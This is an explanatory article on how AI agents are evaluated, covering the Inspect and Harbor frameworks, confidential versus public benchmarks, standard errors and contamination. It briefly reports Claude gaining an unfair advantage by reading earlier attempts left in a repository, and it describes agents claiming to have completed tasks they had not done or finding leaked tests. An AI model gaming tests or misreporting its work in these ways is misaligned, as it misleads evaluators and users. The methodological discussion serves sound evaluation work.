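# Confidential and public evaluation of AI agents, and the conflicts of interest in shared test frameworks

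## How AI agents are tested, by whom and when

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or files. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent asked to repair a program opens the files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. The software around the model, called the agent harness, gives the model its tools, controls how much of the earlier work the model receives as input and passes its actions on to the computer.

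Developers test agents to find out whether a change helped, companies test them to decide which one to buy, and governments test them to learn whether a new model has dangerous skills in fields such as hacking or chemistry. Some of this testing is public and uses benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring) that anyone can obtain and run. The rest is confidential and takes place inside the developer's company, or between the developer and an outside tester, often before the model's public release. The same software often runs both kinds of test, and the people who write, run or pay for a test may have a stake in the result.

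### One coding task from start to finish

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve its predictions.

Under its written instructions, the agent may change the training script in any way, provided it keeps using one data file for training and the other for evaluation. The agent must leave its best version of the script in place at the end.

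The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and its own share of the machine's resources. In the main study, the container had 4 processor cores, 6 GB of memory, the starting code, and data on 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and 100,000 from 2006 for evaluation. It had no network access except to the model. Every run began in a fresh container, as a precaution against the agent using material left over from earlier runs. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the history of earlier attempts left in the code repository.

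The model then works in a loop. It reads the rules and the script and writes a command. The harness runs the command in the container and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. The model might build a new input from route and departure time, retrain the program, check the score on the evaluation file, and keep or drop the change. The testers allowed 40 such experiments per run, each lasting at most two minutes.

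A scorer is the test, script or judging model that decides whether, or how well, an attempt succeeded. Here, once the agent stops, the scorer re-runs the agent's script where the agent can't interfere, on a million other flights from 2006 that no agent sees. The score is the chance that the script ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the starting code scores 0.7148. Across the 312 runs of the main study, the best score from an agent that followed the data rules was 0.7695.

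Many coding benchmarks use a cruder scale, pass or fail. SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, runs each project's own tests, and a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. The parts of a task stay much the same. Harbor's *Overview*, the guide to a framework for running agents, defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script.

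What remains after the run is the log. Its core is the transcript, the full record of the model's outputs, its tool calls and the replies it got. The transcript is separate from the outcome. As Anthropic points out, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so a scorer that reads only the agent's closing message can pass a failure. A log also needs the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and the settings, or nobody can interpret it later. That advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union. (The document formally leaves agent tests out of its scope, though it adds that many of its practices apply to them.)

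An evaluation framework, such as the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, is software for testing agents at scale. It sets up the tasks, runs the agents in isolation, calls the scorer and keeps the logs.

The resulting score depends on both the model and the harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore reports results for each combination of the two on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

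### Four testing situations

Tests differ most in who gets to see what. The table shows the usual arrangement in four situations, though contracts and practices vary.

| Situation | Tasks | Model | Transcripts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark, run by anyone | Everyone, developers included | Anyone with access to it | Whoever runs the test, and the public if the runner posts them | Usually the public |
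| Developer's internal test | The developer | The developer, often before anyone else | The developer | The developer, which chooses what to publish |
| Outside test before release | The tester, and possibly the developer if the tasks pass through its servers | The developer and the tester, under special access | The tester, and the developer as far as the terms and the servers allow | Both parties; the public if they agree to publish |
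| Independent test after release | The tester, or everyone if the benchmark is public | Any customer | The tester, and the public if the tester posts them | Whoever the tester chooses, usually the public |

Running a public benchmark used to take a lot of work, especially for agents, because each benchmark needed its own environment. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes a 2024 collection from the UK institute that lets anyone run dozens of benchmarks, including SWE-bench, against any model with a single command. The drawback, listed in the first cell of the table, is that developers can also read the tasks, and the tasks can end up in a model's training data (contamination).

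Developers run internal tests mostly to improve the product. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and to run the tests on every change to the agent and every new model. A suite of hard tasks should start with a low pass rate, so that there is room to improve. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, the same tasks can be used to detect when a later change breaks something. The developer decides what outsiders learn about the results.

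Outsiders can test a model before release only if its developer agrees, because only the developer has it. In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* mentions that CAISI has evaluated frontier models in partnership with leading American AI organisations, but does not describe individual tests. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, a summary on a small news site, reports that testers may receive models with reduced safeguards and that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. That total may include tests of models already released.

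After a model's release, testers need no special permission to use it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five attempts at each task. Commercial testers and CAISI also evaluate released models. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* prescribes three attempts at each of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, and NIST reports that CAISI has evaluated several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The same organisation can therefore have privileged access to one company's model and only a customer's access to another's.

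### Secrecy, independence and publication

People often use "confidential", "independent" and "transparent" as if one brought the others along. It helps to ask about each separately.

Keeping a test secret guards against a model having already been exposed to the answers, but a test is always secret from someone in particular. The million flights in the delay task were hidden from the agent during its run, but they come from a public data set, so a developer could have trained a model on them.

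A third-party evaluator is a tester organisationally separate from the model's developer. This separation removes the most obvious motive for giving a flattering score, but payment or the need for future access may create another.

Is the result published? If not, outsiders cannot check the work, and they may never learn that the test took place.

A test can be secret, independent or publicly reported without being all three. In the Princeton study, academics outside the companies used τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks, and published their results. If a developer runs an unpublished suite on its own model and prints the score in its launch announcement, the test is secret and the result is public, but the tester is not independent. A government programme can combine secrecy with independence. NIST's does so by withholding the test data from the models before the evaluation,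 according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that handle images and text, so it does not yet test agents. Such a programme may or may not publish a given score.

### Validity and reliability

A score is valid for a claim if it supports that claim, so the same score can be valid for a modest claim but not for a bolder one. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes construct validity (whether the test measures the concept it is supposed to measure) from external validity (whether the results carry over to real conditions).

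The flight task has both problems. Its scores support the claim that an agent improved this program on unseen flights from 2006. But when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the gain over the starting code remained, so the claim that agents improve the program in general has to be much weaker. The scores also do not show how well anyone can predict delays before departure, because the data include each flight's actual departure time, which the instructions wrongly called the scheduled time. All agents had the same data, so comparisons between them are still valid.

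Faulty scoring can sink a score altogether. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first got 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher at the company then found, among other problems, that the scorer rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive harness, the model got 95%. (One may wonder whether an error in the model's favour would have drawn the same scrutiny.)

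A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. A reliable score can still be invalid. If the tests require a file at a location not given in the instruction, a capable agent may fail every time. Reliability was poor in the flight task, for which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six combinations of harness and model 52 times. The standard deviation between identical runs of a typical combination was 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. Given the differences they saw, comparing three runs of one combination with three of another would have ranked the weaker one higher 28 to 44 percent of the time.

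Confusingly, the Princeton University researchers use "reliability" to mean whether the agent itself behaves consistently, copes with small changes and fails without much damage. An agent can easily be unreliable in this sense even when its score is measured reliably. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. One agent, built on the coding model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts per task, it would solve 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. Ten runs are enough to estimate the 34.4% average fairly precisely, even though the agent is erratic.

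### The standard error of a pass rate

The standard error is the usual first estimate of how far a score might be off through chance. Give each task a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. If the share of passes is *p*, the variance of a single result is *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent results has that variance divided by *n*, and the standard error is its square root:

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

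For 100 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the result is compatible with a true pass rate from about 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

When two agents are tested on separate samples of tasks, the difference between their scores is less certain than either score alone. If each scores about 50% on 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, which reduces the error when the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

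The formula treats the tasks as independent random draws from a large pool of similar tasks. Its result therefore combines luck on each task during a run with luck in which tasks went into the test, whereas repeated runs on the same tasks vary only because of the first. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% on the 500 tasks, with single runs between 21.4% and 26.4%. The standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points, while the formula gives 1.9 because it also allows for a different draw of tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its work on evaluation statistics, makes the same distinction: the simple method suits claims about similar tasks in general but gives too wide an interval for claims about the fixed set.

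Only repeated attempts at each task can separate the randomness in an agent's performance from the variation due to the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts per task cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, is no substitute for repeated attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature zero.

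The formula leaves out variation that affects many results at once. If the containers run short of memory, many tasks fail together, and a second run on better machines can score well outside the first run's interval. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) puts the effect of the computing set-up at several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

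An agent that fails one task will probably fail others that closely resemble it, so a test with many similar tasks holds less information than its task count suggests. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a mathematics test whose 2,500 questions are 250 problems in several languages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. A coding benchmark that takes many of its tasks from a few projects may well have the same problem, in which case its standard error should be calculated with tasks grouped by project.

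## One framework for public benchmarks, private tests and training

Public and confidential tasks can use the same code to start a container, run an agent in it and score the result. Few testers want to write that code twice, and many now use code written by others. Two open-source frameworks that provide it are Inspect, from a government institute, and Harbor, from the makers of a public benchmark.

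### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect in May 2024 and runs many of its own tests of frontier models on it. TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform* lists the three parts of an Inspect task as datasets, solvers and scorers. The dataset holds the test items, each with a prompt and a target output. The solver makes an attempt at each prompt, either by calling the model once or by running an agent with tools, and the scorer judges the attempt. Because the parts are separate, a tester can swap in a new agent or a stricter scorer without changing the rest.

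AISI runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment like the container in the flight-delay task. Afterwards, the tester can read through the run in Inspect's log viewer to find out what went wrong.

Inspect's licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the software without publishing their changes, so a tester can keep a private version. Inspect Evals, the public library of ready-made benchmarks, started with dozens of tests in 2024. It held more than 200 by June 2026, according to AISI.

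Two outside testers of unreleased models, METR and Apollo Research, have moved to Inspect. METR built its own cloud platform on top of it. Apollo replaced its own framework, on which it had run tens of thousands of test items, after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* justifies the move mainly by the work it would save. Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used other software, and it expected Inspect to supply features, such as secure sandboxes, that would have taken it months to build. The drawbacks were less control over design decisions, longer waits for features, and perhaps weeks of converting old tests and finding new bugs. Users of a shared framework also depend on its maintainers, and quick replies from Inspect's developers helped persuade Apollo to switch.

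Inspect does not cover everything a large tester needs, so in June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the surrounding infrastructure that includes some of the code. The guide has five layers: Evaluate (Inspect itself), Isolate (containment matched to the risk), Connect (a checkpoint between researchers and model providers that records calls and controls costs), Run (the researcher's working platform) and Scale (supercomputers for the largest models with downloadable weights). Confidential testing depends on much of this infrastructure, because Inspect alone does not control who may call a model or read the results.

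### Harbor

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, came out in May 2025. According to Harbor's *Motivation*, its makers were surprised to find users building their own tests on it, tuning prompts and training models. That November, Merrill and Shaw (2025) responded in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* with a harder version of the benchmark and a separate framework, Harbor, which they offered from the start for "evaluating and optimizing agents".

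A Harbor task is a folder. Harbor's *Task Structure* specifies its contents:

- an instruction, which the agent reads
- a recipe for building the container
- a settings file with time limits, memory and internet access
- a test script, which writes a number into a reward file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure
- optionally a solution, which a dummy agent can run to confirm that the task is solvable

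Harbor copies the test script into the container only at run time. Under the older Terminal-Bench format, task writers sometimes mistakenly built the tests into the container, where an agent might find them. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists this among the errors the new layout prevents.

A team can use Harbor's task folder format without using Harbor's own software. Meridian Labs, whose founder JJ Allaire also created Inspect, maintains a package that runs Harbor tasks inside Inspect. The catalogue in AISI's *Evals* lists Terminal-Bench 2.0 and dozens of other Harbor benchmarks alongside Inspect's own.

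Harbor also has built-in support for popular agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Its reference agent, Terminus-2, gives any model a single tool, a terminal session. A tester can run competing agents on the same tasks by changing the agent's name in the launch command. Shaw and Marten (2026) estimate in *Everything Is a Rollout* that Harbor's public registry holds 300 to 400 sets of tasks, and report that the coding-agent company Cognition has moved all its evaluations to Harbor.

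### A public task and a secret task in the same pipeline

Suppose a tester has two Harbor tasks, one from Terminal-Bench and one that it wrote and has shown to nobody. To run either one, Harbor first needs the task's folder. Anyone can download the public task from the registry. The tester can publish the secret task to the same registry as private, which makes it visible only to members of the organisation that published it, according to Harbor's *Publishing a task*. A tester who would rather not leave the task on someone else's server can run it from a local folder.

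Next, the framework builds the container and opens or closes its internet connection. With a public task, an open connection lets the agent look up the answer. One version of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks, therefore blocks the code-sharing site GitHub and cuts the agent off from the project's edit history. With a secret task, the greater risk is a leak. Closing the container's connection does not fully prevent one, because the model usually runs on its provider's servers, and the harness sends those servers the instruction and the output of every command.

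The agent now works on both tasks in the same way, and the test script scores them identically, but different people may be allowed to call the model. For unreleased models, METR routes requests through an internal proxy that checks each one, and only the researchers on that evaluation can generate or see the outputs.

The log of a secret task needs as much protection as the task itself, since it contains the instruction and often most of a solution. Harbor keeps uploaded results private unless the user chooses otherwise. The same upload feature was used to build the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Harbor's *Stop zipping your job results* (2026), so one command option determines whether a result is kept confidential or published.

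The framework's own usage statistics are a less obvious source of leaks. By default, Harbor collects the names of the models and agents in each job, the number of tasks and the average reward. It does not intentionally collect instructions, file paths or the names of private tasks, and it does not record who the user is. This is harmless for a public benchmark, but a tester may have promised to keep an unreleased model's name and average score confidential. One setting turns the statistics off, and using a codename for the model would give some protection if someone forgot to do so.

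The code can also reveal confidential details. METR's agents are public, and its core staff can read the code that analyses the results. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret fork of both, a separate copy that only the people working on that evaluation can open. METR says this is to prevent accidental leaks and limit the damage if someone breaks in. Adapting an agent to a new model can mean adding the model's name, its tool format or the length of text it can handle, so a shared copy might reveal these details. The dates of the edits would also show when the test took place.

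Outsiders can't compare the secret fork with the public version. If someone improved a prompt or raised a time limit in the fork, the new score would no longer be strictly comparable with earlier ones, and a reader of the public code couldn't tell. Publishing a list of the changes after the model's release would remove most of this doubt.

### Comparable results, inspected code and lower cost

More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, so a confidential test that uses it relies partly on work that outsiders have read and corrected. Allaire argued for sharing benchmarks too, because separate private versions meant duplicated work and no peer review. Users can find faults in public tasks. For example, one task in the first version of Terminal-Bench depended on YouTube, whose defences against bots kept changing, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. The public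 can't find such faults in secret tasks, even if it can help correct the framework used to run them.

A common pipeline also removes some reasons for scores to differ, but two tests with the same name may still differ. To bring an existing benchmark into Harbor, someone writes an adapter that translates its tasks into the common format, then checks for parity by running the same agent on both versions. These checks can rely on few runs. On one of the two tasks in RExBench, which tests whether agents can extend published research, the agent scored 100% in Harbor and 66.67% in the original, but each version was run only three times, so the gap could be a real difference or the result of one unlucky run.

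Other differences are deliberate. AISI's catalogue lists two versions of SWE-bench Pro with 731 tasks each, and only one entry mentions the defences against looking up answers. The catalogue also has two entries for Frontier-CS, a set of computer science problems, one with 238 problems and the other with 172.

The software also changes quickly. AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) came out on 20 May and AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on 26 September. Evaluators should therefore report the version and the adapter beside a published score as well as in the log.

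The clearest example of lower cost is the set of 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks in Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*. Its makers started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, all translated into Harbor's format. They kept the 1,311 that three frontier models together solved in at most 6 of 18 attempts. An AI auditor then removed tasks that looked broken or hard for trivial reasons, which left 307, and human reviewers chose 100 of these. After several rounds of repairs, 82 remained.

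The trials behind this selection cost more than $300,000 in computing, whereas one agent can now attempt all 82 tasks for a few hundred dollars. Most of the saving comes from running fewer tasks, but selecting tasks from 54 benchmarks would have been far more work without a common format. Scores on the smaller set are less precise. When the set was released, the best agent, GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI, solved 25.6% of the tasks, with a standard error of almost 5 percentage points by the simple formula for a pass rate.

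### Shared bugs and default settings

In the same selection, human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In GAIA2, a test of agents in a simulated environment, a helper program never triggered the events that the tasks required, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. This fault spoiled the whole benchmark for every agent tested on it. A fault in the core of Harbor or Inspect could affect even more results, in both public leaderboards and confidential reports.

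Results affected by a bug in the shared framework are easier to correct for public benchmarks than for confidential evaluations. Once maintainers fix the bug, anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a released model. An outside tester whose access has ended may be unable to repeat a confidential evaluation, and readers of the tester's report may never learn that the bug affected the results.

Default settings can distort a comparison even when the code works as intended. Harbor-Index based its time limits on trial runs in which Claude, Gemini and GPT models had 24 hours for each task. It set the final limit at about 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's time, or at three hours if all of them failed. Under these limits, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 ran out of time on about 11% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 on 32%, and open-weight models on 31 to 46%.

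The open models took no more steps than GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but each step took longer. They also ran through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, whereas the others ran through their developers' own connections. Part of the gap may therefore reflect server speed. Terminal-Bench defends the time limits by arguing that real users want tasks solved quickly. That is reasonable for a company choosing a product, but a government that wants to know whether a model can carry out an attack at all should allow more time.

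Harbor describes Terminus-2 as a neutral test bed, and it does treat every model alike, but it cannot read images. Some tasks were solved with only one of two harnesses, either Terminus-2 or the model's alternative harness, such as Claude Code. Among those that required reading a figure, board or photograph, the alternatives led by 12 to 1. Among the rest, Terminus-2 led by 39 to 37. Terminus-2 also requires every command in JSON, a strict data format, and the open models made at least one formatting error in 7.3% of their runs with it. GPT-5.5 and Opus almost never made one. Overall, Terminal-Bench found no statistically significant difference between Terminus-2 and the alternatives in the number of tasks solved, so these effects matter most for particular tasks and weaker models.

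The choice of tasks is also a kind of default. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the three models whose failures decided which tasks went into Harbor-Index, and it then appeared in the results. A model tends to do worse on tasks selected partly because it failed them. The filter used only the predecessors of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the comparison probably understates Gemini's relative performance.

### Training on the test format

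In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. A Harbor task already has everything needed for this training. In the sample code of Harbor's *RL*, the training program takes its reward from the same test result that would count towards a benchmark score. Shaw and Marten treat training data and tests as the same kind of object, an "environment", but warn that an agent can overfit to familiar tasks.

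Developers have good reasons to want one framework for testing and training. Ruan, Griggs and colleagues, who connected Harbor to the training library SkyRL, point out that using the same agent logic throughout prevents drift between the agent a developer trains and the agent it tests. Experts also write tasks and sell them to AI companies for training. Shaw guesses that this trade, together with other kinds of data, is worth several billion dollars. AISI's catalogue lists LiteCoder-RL, which consists of 602 training tasks, among its coding benchmarks. It also includes SWE-smith, a tool that can produce unlimited tasks in the style of SWE-bench from any Python project.

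Practice on similar tasks can make a model better at the work, but it can also teach habits that suit the format, such as guessing what a test script will check or where it will look for a file. Those habits would help on many Harbor benchmarks and much less outside them, so higher scores on ten such benchmarks at once are weaker evidence of general skill than they appear. Searching the training data for the exact text of the test would not detect this problem.

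A developer can also train on the test itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *Harbor RL*, a worked example for users of the company's training tool Tinker, does this openly. The first command downloads the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the second trains the model Kimi K2.6 on them. Each batch contains four attempts at each of eight tasks, so about eleven batches cover the whole benchmark. A separate script evaluates a model on the same 89 tasks, and the recipe sets none of them aside for testing. The example shows that a developer can easily turn a public benchmark into a training set, but not that anyone has done so to inflate a published score.

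The recipe also doesn't show how much the training helps, because it gives no scores from before and after. Its only results are 15.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 29.0% on SWE-bench Verified, for Kimi K2.6 with a short limit on how much text the model could handle at once. Both scores mostly reflect that limit, since 44 of the 89 attempts on Terminal-Bench and 303 of the 500 on SWE-bench Verified ended because the text grew too long.

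Evidence from other software makes some effect likely. Uni-Agent's *RL Training* reports that three models' scores rose by 5.4, 5.8 and 14.6 percentage points after they were trained on coding tasks with the same software that runs them in normal use. *ProRL Agent* (2026) reports strong gains on SWE-bench Verified for three sizes of model after training on software tasks. Neither set of results separates better programming from familiarity with the type of test, and neither involved Harbor.

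An experiment could help distinguish memorised solutions from learned test conventions. A developer would train a model on a random half of the Terminal-Bench tasks, then measure its improvement on that half, on the other half and on command-line tasks in a different format. Improvement on the first half alone would point to memorised solutions. If the model improved on both halves but not on the other format, it would probably have learned the test's conventions. Terminal-Bench 2.0 would provide only about 45 tasks in each half, so a score of 50% would have a standard error of more than 7 points, and only a large effect would be detectable.

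## Choosing what to publish and what to withhold

Terminal-Bench published its tasks and test scripts, so any developer can train a model on them. Keeping a new benchmark's tasks secret can prevent this, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Benchmark designers have to decide early, because they can publish secret tasks later but can't take back published ones.

### Content and design

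In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the prompts, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the formula for combining results into one score. The design is what the benchmark claims to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

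In a Harbor task, the instruction, the test script and the solution are content. Design includes the claim that a set of such tasks measures skill at repairing unfamiliar Python projects, and any study that supports it. The harness, time limit and internet settings fit neither category well, but a tester can usually publish them because they affect scores and reveal little about the tasks.

Scoring is harder to classify. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content, but elsewhere they list scoring criteria among the things designers should disclose. In a coding benchmark, the makers can announce that a repair must pass the project's tests but withhold the tests themselves, because publishing them would reveal to an agent what to write. Readers then know the criterion but can't check whether the tests apply it correctly.

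### How secrecy changes a developer's incentives

The case for keeping test tasks private comes partly from economics. Truong and colleagues describe testing as a game in which the benchmark's maker first sets how scores are earned, and the developer then decides where to spend its effort. If tuning a model to known tasks takes less effort than improving it generally, and earns the same score, a public benchmark rewards the tuning. Developers have less to tune to when they don't know the tasks.

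Uncertainty about the scoring can help too. In a model by the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, which Truong and colleagues review, the tester announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. Suppose a developer has 12 weeks to improve an agent, and each week adds either 2 points to its bug-repair score or 1 point to its security score. If each counts for half of the overall score, a week on repair adds 1 point overall and a week on security adds half a point, so the developer spends all 12 weeks on repair and gains 12 points.

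Now suppose the tester will count only one of the two scores and won't reveal which. Twelve weeks on repair gains either 24 points or nothing, while four weeks on repair and eight on security gains 8 points either way. The second plan has a lower average, but a developer that can't risk a zero will prefer it, and its agent improves at both skills. This result assumes that the developer is that cautious and that it knows more than the tester about which skill is easier for it to improve.

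However, a hidden rule can sort people less accurately than a public one, particularly if its maker doesn't know what those people believe the rule to be. Other researchers in this field have calculated this loss, which they call the "price of opacity". Developers who guess wrongly about a secret benchmark might likewise work on the wrong skills. Publishing the design should reduce this problem, because developers would at least know what the test is meant to measure. In another model, people who pool their information can work out more of a hidden rule than others can, which would favour developers with many past scores to compare. None of these models is about AI benchmarks, so they support the proposal only by analogy.

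### What four test makers disclose

The SAT, the American university admissions test, comes closest to the proposal. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the questions confidential and supervises the exams. It also publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. For a coding benchmark, the equivalent of those studies would be one showing that agents with higher scores do better work in real projects. Secrecy is easier for the SAT because candidates forget most of what they read, whereas the company that runs a model can store every prompt it receives.

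NIST tests every company's face recognition algorithm on secret images under the same conditions, then publishes detailed reports, including differences in error rates between demographic groups. Truong and colleagues call these tests the gold standard in their field, although they rate the openness of the design as only moderate in their own table. Face recognition is easier to score than program repair in one respect, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. A program can have many correct repairs, and a secret scorer may accept only some of them.

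In July 2026 NIST began to extend the approach to other kinds of AI through the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on withheld data. NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers contribute an unpublished data set with a task and receive measurements of how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. AITE started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, data sets and fields.

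According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the evaluation period starts in August 2026. A public leaderboard will name each model and give its scores with their uncertainty. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few data sets may not carry over to new ones.

The data providers propose the tasks, so the validity of an AITE score depends heavily on material that outsiders can't inspect. The overview has no rule for companies that supply both a data set and a model, though the separate participation agreement may.

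Stanford's HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is at the open end of the range. Its makers publish the prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring scripts for 42 scenarios and seven kinds of measurement. Anyone can rerun or dispute a result, and anyone can train on the prompts. Even HELM has an exception, a medical version that withholds some items to protect patients. (Most of Truong's co-authors work at Stanford too.)

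Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards use private test sets written by experts. The company, which also sells training data to model developers, describes its methods in general terms and excludes models that may already have seen the prompts. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, study particular mistakes or confirm that the exclusions worked. Scale AI keeps the test content as private as Truong and colleagues would like, but it publishes too little for anyone to judge what a score means.

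Truong and colleagues rated openness and trust in these comparisons by their own judgement, and they did not measure how much each arrangement distorts scores. They also concede that none of their examples, which include the chatbot-ranking site Chatbot Arena, fully matches their proposal. The SAT and the face recognition tests make it plausible that private content and public design can work together, but this combination remains largely untried for agents.

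### Full openness, full secrecy and delayed publication

Supporters of full openness argue that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and favours whoever has inside access. They would fight contamination by continually adding new tasks. This can work while the tasks are fresh, but each one can end up in training data once it is released, so somebody has to keep paying for replacements. Scores from different editions are also not comparable unless the new tasks are as hard as the old ones.

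A session description in the programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, makes the opposite case, in favour of private-only benchmarks. Their makers would never publish them, and would run them under controlled conditions and refresh them continually. The argument is that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if a model has never seen the benchmark.

That holds only if the tasks also stay unseen during testing, and even then a model can train on close imitations of them. Full secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner of a private benchmark alone decides who may take it, which tasks it contains and how to score them.

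Wohnig and colleagues propose a design, PeerBench, in which testers keep the tasks secret until the models have taken them and retire a fixed share after each round. Before the round, the testers publish a hash of each task and its answer. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Later the testers reveal a random sample of the tasks, and others can check that the hashes match. A match proves that nobody rewrote those tasks after seeing the results. It doesn't prove that the tasks were fair, but reviewers can judge that by reading the sample.

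A benchmark that retires tasks after each round needs a steady supply of new ones. If it has 300 tasks and retires a third each time, its makers need 100 replacements per round. Wohnig and colleagues propose a statistical correction for differences in difficulty between rounds, but their paper presents only a prototype. Reviewers will also find some errors only after companies have advertised the scores, so the testers would need to publish corrections.

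### Public, semi-private and private parts

Many benchmarks mix the approaches by dividing their tasks into sets with different rules. ARC-AGI, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a series of puzzle benchmarks. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few coloured grids, each with a transformed copy, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) gives the division of the first version:

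- 400 public training tasks, which show the format
- 400 public evaluation tasks, on which researchers can test their own systems
- 100 semi-private tasks, for systems that depend on commercial models
- 100 private tasks, for systems that run without any outside service

The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but they have passed through commercial model providers' servers and may have leaked there. Testing a commercial model on the private set would expose that set in the same way. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation accepts record scores only on these two sets.

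If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones, it may have learned the public ones. The comparison works only if the sets are equally hard. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2* that the public evaluation set in ARC-AGI-1 was generally easier than the private one. For the second version, they tested the puzzles on 407 people and assigned puzzles to sets so that average human accuracy differed by at most 1 percentage point between the sets. That doesn't guarantee equal difficulty for a model. Puzzles that were already public stayed in the public set, and most of the new ones went into the hidden sets.

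A gap between public and semi-private scores can be hard to interpret even when the two sets are matched. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that his system solved 76.1% of the public evaluation set and 72.9% of the semi-private set. He ran the public evaluation himself, while the official semi-private run used a mode in which OpenAI doesn't retain the data. That mode also disabled the model's tools, and the run coincided with faults in OpenAI's service. The 3.2-point gap is also smaller than the standard error of the semi-private score alone, which is about 4.1 points for 120 tasks.

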